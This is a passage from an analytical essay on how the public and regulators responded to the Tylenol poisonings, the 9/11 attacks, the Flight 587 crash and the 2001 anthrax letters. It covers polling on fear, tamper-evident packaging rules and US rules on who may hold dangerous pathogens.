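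Two people died in Washington State in 1991 after someone put cyanide in packages of Sudafed, a cold medicine. The packaging met the FDA's standard, and the tampering left clear signs. The fake capsules were larger than the real ones and lacked the company logo, and someone had cut the foil on the back of the package. The victims evidently missed these signs or did not understand them.

The FDA considered banning two-piece capsules, which had been involved in every known death from contaminated non-prescription drugs. It decided against a ban because many people find capsules easy to swallow, some medicines are hard to make in any other form, and a ban might give customers a false sense of security about tablets. Its final rule of 1998, also titled *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements*, required these capsules to be sealed. The rule also replaced the term "tamper-resistant" with "tamper-evident",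 to remind people that no package can keep out a determined poisoner.

### What the public blamed

Johnson & Johnson commissioned surveys soon after the 1982 murders. Moore reports that 94% of consumers knew Tylenol was connected with the poisonings, and that 87% of Tylenol users said they realised the maker was not responsible. But 61% of users said they were unlikely to buy the Extra-Strength capsules again, and half said the same of Tylenol tablets, although nobody had poisoned those. Many users were therefore wary of the brand as well as the capsules.

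The company had an interest in the answers, and people who said it was not responsible for the murders could still have thought that it should have packed its pills more safely. Sales also suggest that people avoided the whole brand. TIME reported that Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35% to 7%. The recall explains part of the drop, because shops had no capsules to sell. But by Moore's account, the recalled capsules made up only 35 to 40% of the Tylenol line. If customers had kept buying the other Tylenol products as before, the brand would have had a market share of roughly 21 to 23%.

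A year after the murders, Tylenol's market share was back to nearly 29%, although the killer was still free. Most customers had returned, but that does not prove they had stopped worrying. Johnson & Johnson had put the capsules in triple-sealed packages and given away 80 million coupons worth $2.50 each. Its sales staff had made a million visits to doctors and pharmacists. The new seals may have reassured people as an arrest might have, or people may have come back because the coupons got them a free bottle.

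Investors also expected the damage to fall mainly on Tylenol. Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain (1992), in *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices*, estimated that Johnson & Johnson lost about 29% of its market value, or $2.31 billion. The recall cost about $100 million before tax. The estimated loss in market value is roughly twice the fall Moore reported for the first few days, so the estimate probably depends on the period chosen and on how the shares would otherwise have performed.

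*The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital* (Mitchell, 1989) likewise found that the company's losses far exceeded its direct costs and the losses it shared with other makers of painkillers. Mitchell relates this to an economic theory in which a trusted brand name is a guarantee of quality, so a firm loses a great deal if customers stop trusting the brand. Of the later poisonings, only the 1986 Tylenol case brought significant stock-market losses; the other poisoned brands had less of a reputation to lose.

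By 1986 consumers seemed to think the risk extended beyond Tylenol. Citeline's *McNeil Tylenol Caplet and Tablet Production Is Running Triple Time* reported a Johnson & Johnson survey in which 87% of 400 users of pain relievers thought such a poisoning could happen with any brand of capsule. One wholesaler held off ordering competitors' capsules because it expected fear to spread to all capsules. But the supermarket chain Giant put up notices saying that McNeil did not make the chain's own-label painkillers, which suggests Giant still thought shoppers were avoiding the McNeil name. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product*, Burke called both poisonings "an act of terrorism pure and simple" and insisted that capsules were not the only product at risk.

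### Accidental deaths from the same drug

Accidental acetaminophen deaths in the federal count averaged about 157 a year from 2001 through 2010, more than twenty times the number of people the Chicago poisoner killed. *FDA Caves In to Industry, Fails to Adequately Address Acetaminophen (TYLENOL) Overdoses* (2002), from the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, includes deliberate overdoses and gives an average of 458 deaths and more than 26,000 hospital admissions a year. Public Citizen, the consumer group that publishes the newsletter, was campaigning for tighter limits on the drug.

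Many of the accidental victims had taken only a little more than the recommended maximum of 4 grams a day. In 282 cases of unintended liver damage in adults, the median dose was 5 grams a day. About a quarter of the patients with liver damage in the FDA's records had taken more than one product containing acetaminophen, which is easy to do because hundreds of medicines contain it under different brand names.

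In September 2002 an FDA advisory committee met to discuss the problem. Public Citizen asked for a lower daily maximum, weaker tablets and an end to most combination products. It cited Britain, where limits on tablets per pack appeared to have reduced overdoses, liver transplants and deaths. The committee recommended only modest changes to the label. According to the newsletter, the *British Medical Journal* had obtained a draft showing that FDA officials wanted to discuss tablet strength and combination products, and reported that the agency dropped these topics to avoid offending Johnson & Johnson.

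After that meeting, the warning about severe liver damage that the expert panel had recommended in 1977 took another seven years. In 2011 the FDA asked manufacturers of prescription combination painkillers to limit acetaminophen to 325 milligrams per tablet or capsule by 2014. The limit did not cover ordinary Tylenol. McNeil later began printing a reminder on its bottle caps that the product contains acetaminophen. Packaging World reported this as an effort to reduce accidental overdoses.

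### Why the seal came so much faster than the warning

| Harm | Measure | Time to the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people poisoned with Tylenol, 1982 | Tamper-resistant packages | Five weeks |
| Three people poisoned with capsules, 1986 | Two protective features, or sealed capsules | About three years |
| Two people poisoned with Sudafed, 1991 | Compulsory capsule seals | Nearly eight years |
| Children accidentally poisoned by household products | Child-resistant packaging law | Most of a decade, from the early 1960s to 1970 |
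| Liver damage from acetaminophen overdoses | Warning on the label | 32 years from the panel's advice |

The low cost of the seal cannot explain the difference by itself, because printing a warning was cheaper. Hamm quotes FDA estimates that sealing would add one or two cents per package, or $20 million to $40 million a year for about two billion packages. The FDA expected the label changes for all the affected products to have a one-time cost of $5 million to $10 million. The main expense of a liver warning was the risk of losing customers.

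A seal helped Johnson & Johnson win its customers back, and the company unveiled its triple-sealed package six days after the FDA published its rule on tamper-resistant packaging, well before the deadline. The Christian Science Monitor's *US revises package rules for over-the-counter drugs* (1982) reported that the pharmaceutical industry backed the requirements. Its trade association supplied the packaging definitions that the FDA used. Retail Brew's *Total recall* notes that food companies adopted similar seals without an FDA requirement, which suggests that manufacturers saw a benefit in reassuring shoppers.

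Dowdell and colleagues nevertheless found that 28 other drug companies lost about $8.68 billion in market value around the time of the packaging proceedings, and concluded that the regulation had hurt the whole industry. The loss was more than 200 times the FDA's highest estimate of the annual cost, so investors must have feared something besides the cost of the packaging, such as lawsuits or further regulation. Other news could also have depressed all 28 companies' shares in the same few weeks. Hamm's survey is evidence against harm to the industry, since customers were paying price increases well above the added cost per package. The industry probably preferred a single federal rule to a patchwork of local ones, but that doesn't mean it wanted a rule at all.

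The victim's own part in an overdose may also have slowed the response. Someone who dies from a pill laced with cyanide has done nothing wrong, whereas someone who takes ten tablets instead of eight has broken the instructions. The FDA estimated in 2002 that at least 57 to 74% of acetaminophen overdoses were intentional, which made it easier to see the rest as careless exceptions. But the response was also slow when small children swallowed pills, though they were hardly to blame. The government spent much of the 1960s urging parents to lock medicines away before Congress required safer packaging. The FDA had an easier task in 1982, because it already had the legal authority and manufacturers already had the seals.

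A deliberate poisoning is not enough on its own to make regulators act quickly, either. The murders of 1986 and 1991 were as deliberate as those of 1982, but the FDA took years to respond with new rules. It already had a basic standard by then, fewer people had died, and manufacturers were sealing most capsules anyway by the late 1990s. After the Sudafed deaths, the agency also emphasized teaching customers to inspect packages more than it had before. Once a package has a seal, a poisoned customer can seem partly at fault for missing the damage, much as an overdose victim can seem at fault for misreading the label.

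Harm magnification may have made the seven murders of 1982 seem a greater loss than seven accidental deaths, but intent probably mattered more because of how it affected Johnson & Johnson. Because people blamed a murderer, the company could admit that its package was easy to tamper with and still be seen as a fellow victim. To accept the liver warning, McNeil had to admit that its own drug could kill people who took slightly too much, and there was no murderer to blame for those deaths.

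## The attacks of 11 September 2001 and how long the fear lasted

The surveys of Tylenol users were taken soon after each poisoning, but polls on terrorism have run long enough to show whether people were still afraid ten years later. On 11 September 2001, members of the Islamist group al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners, crashed two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon near Washington, and killed nearly 3,000 people. Gallup had been asking Americans about terrorism since 1995, and it asked again in August 2026.

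### Two questions over twenty-five years

In April 2000, 24% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that they or a relative would become a victim of terrorism (Gallup, 2026). On the night of the attacks, 58% were. The figure fell to 49% by late September, then jumped to a record 59% in a poll on 5 and 6 October. Gallup's *Fear of Terrorism Subsides Despite Persistent Concerns About Nation's Security* (2001) connects the jump with the first anthrax case, which became public on 4 October. By the end of November, the figure had fallen to 35%.

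Most of the decline took less than eight weeks, and then it stopped. Worry has since ranged from 28% in January 2004 to 51% in December 2015. It was 46% in 2019, 36% in 2021 and 37% in August 2026, slightly below the 41% average reported in Gallup's *Majority in U.S. Still Say 9/11 Permanently Altered How People Live* (2026).

The share of people who told Gallup that terrorism was the country's most important problem rose sharply after the attacks, then fell almost to zero. From 1939 until early September 2001, so few people named terrorism that Gallup never reported it as a separate answer. A month after the attacks, 46% named it. The share fell below 10% in April 2003 and stayed at or below 4% for nearly five years from February 2010. It was under 0.5% in August 2026 and 1% in September.

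Most of the increase in people naming terrorism as the country's most important problem came from a temporary drop in the share naming an economic one. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that 39% named an economic problem just before the attacks, 20% in October 2001 and 40% in February 2002. The same happened after the Paris and San Bernardino attacks in late 2015, when the share fell from 39% in November to 21% in December and returned to 39% in February 2016.

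Personal worries do not compete in this way, because a person can worry about terrorism and the mortgage at the same time. Telling a pollster "somewhat worried" also takes little effort. Of the 37% who were worried in August 2026, 26% were somewhat worried and only 11% were very worried. The share who were very worried had been 24% in early October 2001 and 4% in April 2000.

Some of the lasting worry predates 2001. In April 1995, just after a truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, 42% of Gallup's respondents were worried, and the readings from 1996 and 1998 were between 32% and 39%. The five readings before the 2001 attacks average 34%, only slightly below the 37% of 2026. But Gallup took most of these early readings soon after an attack or a suspected one, and some of its questions were specifically about an attack like Oklahoma City. The only reading from a quiet period is the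 24% of April 2000. The attacks left about 13 points of extra worry if that reading is the right baseline, but only about 3 if the average is.

In 2026, 28% of Americans aged 18 to 29 were worried about terrorism, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group were at most five years old when the attacks happened. Their level of worry was near the level of 2000, as it should be if memory of the attacks keeps worry high. But older people may worry more about terrorism whatever they remember, and a single poll can't separate the two explanations.

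### How later attacks revived the fear

Americans reacted to attacks abroad as well as at home. The table gives their answers to both questions around four attacks.

| Attack | Worried before | Worried just after | Worried later | Named terrorism as the top problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York and Washington, September 2001 | 24% (April 2000) | 58% | 35% (November 2001) | 46%, then under 10% by April 2003 |
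| Madrid trains, March 2004 | 40% (February) | Not asked | 34% (August) | Up to 19% during 2004 |
| London trains and bus, July 2005 | 38% (June) | 47% | 41% (December) | 17% |
| Paris and San Bernardino, November and December 2015 | 49% (June) | 51% | 42% (June 2017) | 16%, then 4% by June 2016 |

Personal worry about terrorism rose by nine points after the attacks in London, then fell by six within five months. It hardly moved after the Paris attacks in 2015, because it had already been climbing all year as the Islamic State group seized territory and killed hostages. The share of people who named terrorism as the country's top problem had barely changed during the group's rise, but it went from 3% to 16% in the month after the Paris attacks. By January 2016 it had fallen to 9%. People seem to worry about an enemy for as long as they keep hearing about it, but to call it the country's main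 problem only soon after a deadly attack.

The effect of the Madrid train bombings is harder to judge. Riffkin (2015), in *Americans Name Terrorism as No. 1 U.S. Problem*, attributes the 19% to the bombings. The Cato Institute attributes the spikes of 2004 to official warnings of an attack before that year's presidential election. Gallup didn't repeat the worry question until August, so its results can't settle the matter.

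Worry could also jump without any attack. It was 48% on 7 to 9 February 2003, as war with Iraq approached, and 36% ten days later. Gallup asked only half its sample the question in the earlier poll, so some of that swing is probably chance, and a rise of a few points after any one attack may be partly chance too.

American forces killed Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, in May 2011, but his death made little lasting difference to Americans' fear of terrorism. The next day 62% thought another attack was likely within weeks, up from 39% in late 2009, presumably because they expected revenge. By August, Gallup found that this share had fallen to 38%, while 36% were personally worried, the same as in June 2009. Bin Laden had followers, and the hijackers had all died in the attack, so an arrest could not have shown that the danger was over, as it might have in the Tylenol case.

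### What frightened people did

In the first weeks, people who worried more about terrorism also reported more distress. In October 2001 the Pew Research Center found that 62% of people who were very worried about terrorism had felt depressed in the past few days, compared with 28% of those who were not too worried or not worried at all. In the first group 37% had trouble sleeping, compared with 10% in the second. Anxious people may worry more and sleep worse whatever the news. The University of Michigan interviewed 613 adults right after the attacks and again later, and WWRN's *Poll* reports that 37% said both times that the attacks had shaken their sense of safety a great deal or a good amount.

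Many people also became reluctant to fly. On the day of the attacks, 48% of Americans were less willing to fly. After several earlier airliner crashes, the figure was only about one in five, according to Gallup's *Americans Were Breathing Easier Prior to Yesterday's Crash* (2001). This is one of the few direct comparisons between reactions to an attack and to accidents involving the same technology, though the attack destroyed four aircraft in one morning and killed far more people. The figure was still 33% a year later and 26% in 2021, after two decades without another such hijacking in the United States.

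Those later answers probably overstate what people did. In the same 2021 poll, 28% of Americans said the attacks had permanently changed how they lived, up from 18% in September 2002. A change in habits should be most obvious soon after the event, so people may use the question to express how much the attacks mattered to them. Air travel did recover, though it took more than three years, according to the Cato Institute.

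The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that people died because they avoided flying and drove instead, which is much more dangerous. He estimated 353 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001, more than the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes, and later put the figure for the first twelve months after the attacks at 1,595. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes the dispute that followed.

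In 2009, Su and colleagues pointed out that Gigerenzer had not tested whether the increases were larger than chance would produce. Americans drove 2.9% more in those three months than a year earlier, but driving had been growing by about 2.9% a year since 1970. They found no significant rise in road deaths nationally. They did find one in the Northeast, where people were not driving significantly more but the police were issuing more citations for drink and drugs. They attributed the rise to worse driving caused by stress after the attacks.

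In 2012, Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier replied by looking at each state separately. In the last months of 2001, monthly driving rose by 27.2 miles per inhabitant over the previous year, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the five years before. The increase was largest in states with many highways or many cars per person, and road deaths rose where driving rose, with no clear relation to the distance from New York. This pattern is hard to explain by stress alone and makes a real shift from flying to driving likely. The total of 1,595 deaths is much less certain because it depends on what the death toll would have been without the attacks.

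After the Madrid bombings, which killed 191 people, Spaniards avoided trains for about two months. Road traffic also fell, and road deaths fell with it. Spain had lived through decades of bombings, which may have made one more attack less of a shock, and Spaniards had fewer cars to switch to than Americans did.

In London, where bombs on three Underground trains and a bus killed 52 people, some passengers switched to cycling. Ayton and colleagues compared the Underground's passenger numbers with a forecast based on the previous ten years. From late June 2005 to the end of March 2006, passengers made 55.6 million fewer journeys than expected, a shortfall of 7.1%. Cycling on the main roads was 10.6% above the forecast, and 214 more cyclists than expected were injured or killed in the second half of 2005. The Underground was running normally again by 4 August, so closures explain only the beginning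 of the shortfall. But when the four-week periods are taken individually, only one, in late August and September, had a shortfall too large to be ordinary variation. Londoners may have avoided the Underground for most of a year, or mainly for the first few months.

Fear of the same kind of attack therefore had quite different consequences depending on the alternatives people had. Counting road deaths would miss most of the reaction in Madrid and London.

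### The crash of American Airlines Flight 587

On 12 November 2001, two months after the attacks, an American Airlines jet bound for the Dominican Republic broke apart three minutes after leaving New York's Kennedy Airport and fell on a neighbourhood in Queens. The crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground. For a few hours the city treated it as another attack, and Mayor Rudolph Giuliani closed the airports and the bridges and tunnels into New York. Democracy Now! (2001) reported that by that night federal investigators had found no evidence of anything but an accident.

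The crash is about as close as real life comes to experiments in which researchers change only the cause of a disaster, because the explanation changed within a day while the wreckage and the death toll stayed the same. The Los Angeles Times article *Twinge of Relief Cuts Tragedy's Dull Ache* describes New Yorkers as visibly relieved on the Tuesday after the crash. Evelyn Schoop, who managed a radiology office, said that "a plane crash that is an accident is only an accident". Shoppers filled the department stores, and local news programmes were already covering other stories.

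Worry about terrorism kept falling after the crash, from about 40% a week before it to 35% two weeks after. The Cato Institute suggests that the crash may have reinforced the alarm of late 2001, as may a passenger's failed attempt in December to blow up a flight with explosives in his shoe. The Gallup figures give little support to either idea, because worry was still 35% in February 2002. Worry may have risen briefly between polls, but any such rise didn't last.

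People did become more nervous about flying. A Newsweek poll found that 37% were less likely to fly in the next twelve months, up from 27% a week earlier. So the crash raised concern about aircraft but not about terrorists. Some of those people may still have suspected a bomb. Younge reported that five years later, many of the victims' relatives, some pilots and at least one member of Congress did not accept that the crash was an accident.

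Americans also followed the crash less closely than its death toll might suggest. In Pew Research Center's *Terrorism Transforms News Interest* (2001), 48% had followed it very closely, compared with 69% for the TWA airliner that exploded off Long Island in 1996. The TWA crash stayed unexplained for much longer, and many people suspected a bomb or a missile. The war in Afghanistan was also in the news in November 2001. Both differences make it difficult to say how much of the gap arose because officials ruled out terrorism quickly.

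Investigators eventually blamed the first officer's excessive use of the rudder in another jet's wake, and the aircraft's design. Sommerlad (2021), in *Flight 587*, notes that the crash led to better pilot training and to technical changes by Airbus, which built the plane. Few people outside aviation heard of these reforms. Most of the passengers came from New York's Dominican community, which still resents how quickly reporters moved on.

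Flight 587 crashed in an American city and killed more people than the attacks in Madrid, London or Paris, yet those foreign attacks moved terrorism back up the list of national problems. An accident in a calmer year might have had a larger effect. In November 2001 people feared something worse, so they were reassured to learn that a fault or a mistake had killed the 265 people. In Slovic's terms, the crash lost most of its signal value once people believed it was an accident.

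### Whether public fear drove the policy

In a paper for the Cato Institute, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart argue from these polls that fear of terrorism has hardly declined since the end of 2001, and that politicians and officials responded to this fear much more than they created it. If they are right, the public will keep demanding protection for as long as it stays afraid.

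Worry about terrorism did not fall back to its 2000 level, though Mueller and Stewart give many reasons why the fear should have faded. Since 2001 Islamist terrorists had killed about six people a year in the United States, which made an American's annual chance of dying in a terrorist attack roughly one in 50 million. The second wave of attacks that intelligence officials expected never came. The government spent well over a trillion extra dollars on domestic security, and officials gradually stopped predicting imminent disaster.

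Their main explanation is that Americans saw Islamist terrorism as part of a hidden foreign conspiracy. The share of Americans who were worried fell from 42% to 24% in the five years after the Oklahoma City bombing, which was a domestic attack. Hundreds of bombings and hijackings in the 1970s, mostly by domestic groups, left no comparable fear. The nearest parallel they find is the fear of American communists, whom people saw as agents of Moscow. About 40% of the public thought them a great or very great danger in 1954, and 30% still did in the mid-1970s, when newspapers had stopped writing about them, so concern could evidently last for twenty years without much media coverage.

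The polls support part of this, since most Americans still wanted the security measures in 2009, when hardly anyone named terrorism as the top problem. But Mueller and Stewart start their count at the end of 2001, after worry had dropped by more than twenty points. They also acknowledge that terrorism lost its place among the country's main problems. Politicians have good reason to watch that ranking, because it reflects what voters are thinking about better than answers to a question about terrorism do.

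Official warnings sometimes raised public fear, as in Mueller and Stewart's own account of the spikes in 2004. Party loyalty also affects worry. Gallup (2019) found that between December 2015 and September 2019, worry fell from 58% to 43% among Republicans and rose from 43% to 49% among Democrats. During that time, a Republican replaced a Democrat as president. Worry was likely to fall somewhat anyway as time passed after the San Bernardino attack, but that can't explain why Democrats became more worried.

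Often there was no clear public demand for specific policies. In an NBC News/Wall Street Journal poll of 9 to 11 November 2001, which PollingReport's *War on Terrorism* reproduces, 43% wanted federal employees to screen airline passengers and 44% preferred private staff under federal supervision. Congress chose federal employees within days. In another Gallup poll, taken while National Guard troops were patrolling airports, nearly seven in ten thought the government's protective efforts were about right, and 24% thought they did not go far enough. The troops and other precautions made 68% feel more secure and only 2% less secure, which undermines Mueller and Stewart's suggestion that visible security may keep people tense.

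The foreign-conspiracy explanation also fits recent evidence poorly. When a Reuters/Ipsos poll asked in August 2026 which ideologically driven attacks were the bigger threat, 61% chose those by domestic extremists and 34% those by foreign ones, according to The Standard's *25 years after 911 Americans fear domestic extremists more than foreign attacks* (2026). Yet personal worry was about the same as in 2021. A foreign enemy may have sustained the fear in the first decade, but people can evidently transfer it to a domestic one.

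Fear probably made almost any strong response acceptable and some measures hard to withdraw later, but it did not determine which measures governments chose.

### What governments changed and what remains in 2026

The largest part of the response was directed at the attackers. The United States invaded Afghanistan in October 2001 and Iraq in 2003, and Congress expanded the government's surveillance powers. In January 2002, only 6% of Americans thought it was a mistake to send troops to Afghanistan. By August 2022, a year after the last troops had left, 50% did. In the 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 48% thought the Afghan war had not been worth it and 21% thought it had. The figures for Iraq were similar. Despite their disappointment with those wars, about six in ten Americans would still support a military response to another major attack.

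A 2008 law let intelligence agencies monitor some communications of US citizens without a warrant until it lapsed in June 2026. The Trump administration has asked Congress to restore the power. In the poll, 65% opposed such monitoring. The law still lasted eighteen years, which suggests that a security power can stay in force long after it loses public support, especially when it has little visible effect on most people's lives.

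Congress also acted on the government's own failures. In 2002 it created the Department of Homeland Security, combining 22 agencies in the hope that they would share information and prevent another attack. Few of the people in the study by Small and colleagues had blamed lax security for the attacks. The share of people confident that the government can protect citizens from terrorism fell from 88% just after the attacks to 55% in August 2026. The decline is largely partisan, with 78% of Republicans confident under a Republican president and 29% of Democrats. The department still exists, and abolishing it would mean moving its border, immigration and disaster-relief work elsewhere, most of which existed before 2001.

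After the attacks, the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over passenger screening, and regulators made airlines fit reinforced cockpit doors. Both measures remain in place. In 2026, 71% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans thought the tighter airport security was worth the disruption to their trips. The Trump administration has studied replacing the federal screeners with private contractors, but 48% of Americans opposed the idea and 23% liked it.

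Airport security lasted even though hardly anyone had blamed the airliners or the companies that built them. Like the seal on a Tylenol bottle, it was a mild form of tool control that kept attackers away from a product everyone else wanted to keep using. People could support strict new rules without turning against aviation. A ban on large airliners would also have prevented a repeat of the attacks, but the sacrifice would have been absurd. The rules inconvenience each of hundreds of millions of passengers only slightly, while anyone who proposes relaxing them risks being blamed for the next hijacking.

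## The anthrax letters of 2001 and the oversight of biological research

Americans knew within days who had carried out the September 11 hijackings, but the government took almost seven years to name the person who had posted the anthrax letters that autumn. By then Congress had rewritten the rules on handling dangerous germs and spent billions of dollars on defences against them. The case therefore shows how a response develops while the attacker is unknown, and how much of it changes when the authorities blame an insider.

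### The letters and the search for the sender

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to news organisations in New York and Florida and to the senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Five people died and 17 fell ill. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), about 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution, and spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms. The Washington sorting centre where two of the dead had worked stayed closed until December 2003.

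The letters carried the date 09-11-01 and the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great", and the first batch was postmarked a week after the hijackings, so most people had good reason to suspect al-Qaeda. But for years investigators did not know whether a foreign state, an international terrorist organisation, a domestic group or a single person was responsible, and they looked into more than 1,000 possible suspects. The biosecurity specialist Elisa Harris recalls in *Dual-Use Threats* that officials and commentators nevertheless spoke of a terrorist attack with a biological weapon as inevitable.

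Some of the evidence pointed to an American laboratory. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which originated in Texas in 1981 and which the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland had kept ever since. By August 2002 it was widely known that the FBI was interested in Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the institute, whom it later cleared. In 2007, using new genetic tests, investigators concluded that the spores descended from a single flask at the institute, which the army scientist Bruce Ivins had created and maintained. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. The New York Sun's *Documents, Feds* reported the following week that the Justice Department considered him "the only person responsible".

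No court tested that claim. A committee of scientists reviewed the laboratory work at the FBI's request, and the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) summarises its findings. The committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain and that its genetic similarities to the spores in Ivins's flask were consistent with the FBI's conclusion. But the FBI had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising independently, and its data did not rule out other sources. The committee took no position on Ivins's guilt. The Justice Department also relied on evidence outside the committee's review, including Ivins's unusual hours in the laboratory just before each mailing. The Army's institute is therefore the probable but unproven source of the anthrax.

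The investigation of the anthrax letters took more than eight years to close, compared with the 60 days assumed in the simulated attack. Even so, worry jumped after the first anthrax case but the increase had disappeared by the end of November 2001, when the FBI was still far from identifying a culprit.

### Restricting who can hold a dangerous pathogen

The U.S. Congress had already ordered a list of dangerous pathogens in 1996, after the Oklahoma City bombing and after a member of a neo-Nazi group obtained plague bacteria by mail. The first list covered about 40 "select agents", human pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to health. Any laboratory that wanted to send or receive one had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), certify that it met safety standards, and disclose the amount and the intended use. A laboratory that kept an agent such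 as anthrax without sending or receiving it did not have to report it.

The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 closed part of this gap by regulating individuals. It made it a crime to knowingly possess a biological agent without a reasonable peaceful purpose, such as genuine research. Prosecutors had previously needed to prove hostile intent, but on Harris's reading, suspects now had to show that their purpose was peaceful. The Act also barred some people from select agents, including fugitives, people under indictment, anyone who had spent more than a year in prison, illegal immigrants, and people from countries on the US terrorism list.

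The bioterrorism law of 2002 required any facility that possessed or used select agents, even if it never shipped them, to register, write a security plan and accept inspections. The Justice Department had to check the background of everyone with access to the agents. The Department of Agriculture set up a parallel system for agents that threaten crops and livestock. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories*, a 2009 briefing for Congress, about 200 institutions destroyed their stocks or gave them away rather than register.

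This was a much stricter form of tool control than the seal on a Tylenol bottle, but it probably would not have stopped Ivins, if he was the culprit. The new checks would catch a fugitive or a convict, but Ivins was an American scientist whom the Army had put in charge of the flask. A national register might have helped the FBI afterwards by listing the laboratories that held anthrax.

Most of the rules about trusted employees came after the government had accused one of sending the letters. In 2010 a federal panel of experts recommended that vetting should include more attention to mental health. In 2012 regulators put 11 select agents in a new top tier. Facilities with any of these agents had to assess staff before giving them access and keep monitoring them afterwards. Regulators also took 22 less worrying agents and toxins off the list and added three viruses.

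The order of events suggests that the rules depended on whom people feared. While people feared terrorists, Congress made it harder for outsiders to obtain pathogens, and after the FBI blamed an insider, regulators began to watch insiders more closely. The pattern has exceptions. Soon after the letters, the Army began work on a programme to check the reliability of its own laboratory staff, though the programme did not formally take effect until 2008. In May 2009, nine months after the FBI blamed Ivins, the government's biosecurity advisers were still asking for tougher vetting of foreigners.

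The second round of rules also came much more slowly. Congress passed the two laws within about eight months of the attack, but the rules on insiders came four years after Ivins was named. Compliance was poor in the meantime. Federal auditors found that 11 of 15 universities, and all eight of the state, local, private or commercial laboratories they examined, did not fully follow the select agent rules.

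### More laboratories after an attack blamed on a laboratory

The government restricted access to dangerous pathogens but also paid many more people to work with them. Funding for civilian biodefence rose from $690 million in the 2001 budget year to $5.4 billion in 2008, according to an estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service. In *The Killers in the Lab*, published two weeks after Ivins's death, Harris (2008) reported that annual spending on research into bioweapons agents at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had grown from $53 million to more than $1.6 billion. Once the laboratories then under construction were finished, the country would have ten times as much space as in 2001 for work on the most dangerous agents, such as the Ebola virus. More than 7,200 researchers had approval to work with anthrax, and experienced researchers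 no longer knew everybody in their field.

If the FBI was right that a biodefence scientist sent the letters, the country had responded to the attack by training thousands more biodefence scientists. Harris argued that the programme risked creating the threat it was supposed to counter. She also listed accidents from the boom years. In 2004 a children's hospital laboratory in California received live anthrax by mistake, and three researchers in Boston caught tularemia, a bacterial disease, from the microbes they were studying.

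The case for the expansion was stronger in 2001 than it looks in hindsight. Laboratories tested more than 120,000 samples for anthrax in the last three months of that year, and the country had too few places that could do such work. Vaccines and rapid tests also protect people no matter who sends the germs. The spending had other causes besides the letters. It had begun to rise slowly in the 1990s, after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to use biological weapons in Tokyo, and other countries were also building high-containment laboratories because of concern about new natural diseases.

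The early suspicion of outsiders probably shaped the response. Congress wrote both laws when al-Qaeda was an obvious suspect, and the PATRIOT Act's list of barred people seems to describe someone from outside the research world. But that suspicion can't explain why the spending kept growing. Hatfill's name was public within months of the 2002 law, so legislators knew that the FBI was looking at the Army's own researchers, and they kept increasing the budget for years.

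Officials may have been preparing for future attackers. Whoever posted the letters had shown that a few envelopes could kill people and close government buildings, and other people might try the same thing. That reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the culprit's identity should also affect the estimate of the danger. If the one successful attacker was an expert with years of access to a military laboratory, and a well-funded cult without such access had failed, then terrorists would probably find the attack harder than officials feared in 2001, and the laboratories themselves should be a greater concern.

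By 2008, universities, companies and half-finished buildings also depended on the money. The official reviews after Ivins's death mostly recommended better vetting, better inspections and a shorter or tiered list. In December 2014 the federal expert panel did ask for a review of how many high-containment laboratories the country needed, but it was responding to a series of accidents.

The attacker may even have wanted the boom. The Justice Department argued that Ivins had a motive because his life's work seemed bound to fail unless something unexpected happened.

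### Reviewing experiments before they begin

The letters had less to do with a third change, the review of dual-use research, which is done for good ends but could also cause serious harm through its results. In February 2001, Australian scientists who were trying to control mice with contraception reported that they had unexpectedly made a lethal mousepox virus. Their paper showed how somebody might make a more dangerous pathogen on purpose. Partly because of the paper, the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee that summer, before the hijackings and the letters, under Gerald Fink, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

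The attacks influenced the report by Fink's committee, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, which came out in October 2003. It listed seven "experiments of concern": those that would show how to defeat a vaccine, make a microbe resistant to drugs, increase its virulence, help it spread, let it infect new species, help it escape detection, or turn it into a weapon.

The report proposed that a researcher planning such an experiment first take it to the institution's biosafety committee. If necessary, that committee would refer it to an NIH advisory committee or to the NIH director. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Fink's committee wanted scientists to keep governing publication themselves.

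The local committees came out of an earlier scare. In the 1970s, NIH responded to fears about genetic engineering with guidelines that prohibited six types of experiment and required institutions to set up committees to check the rest. NIH had dropped all six bans by 1982, as concern about the risks faded. The select agent rules, by contrast, were stricter in most respects ten years after the letters than at the start.

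In 2004 the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, as the Fink report had recommended. The board's 2007 proposal was milder than the report's. Researchers would decide for themselves whether others could directly misapply their results to threaten public health, crops, animals or the environment, and only work that met this test would go to a review committee. The government then took almost five years to adopt a general policy. If fear of bioterrorists had driven this kind of oversight, the government would probably have acted fastest just after the letters, when the fear was greatest.

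Reviewers may also have found too little to make the matter seem urgent. NIH staff reviewed more than 4,000 of the agency's own projects from 2004 to 2009. They first flagged 113 as possible concerns, and experts decided only two met the definition. That could mean dangerous experiments are rare, or that the definition was too narrow to catch them.

### Bird flu papers and laboratory accidents

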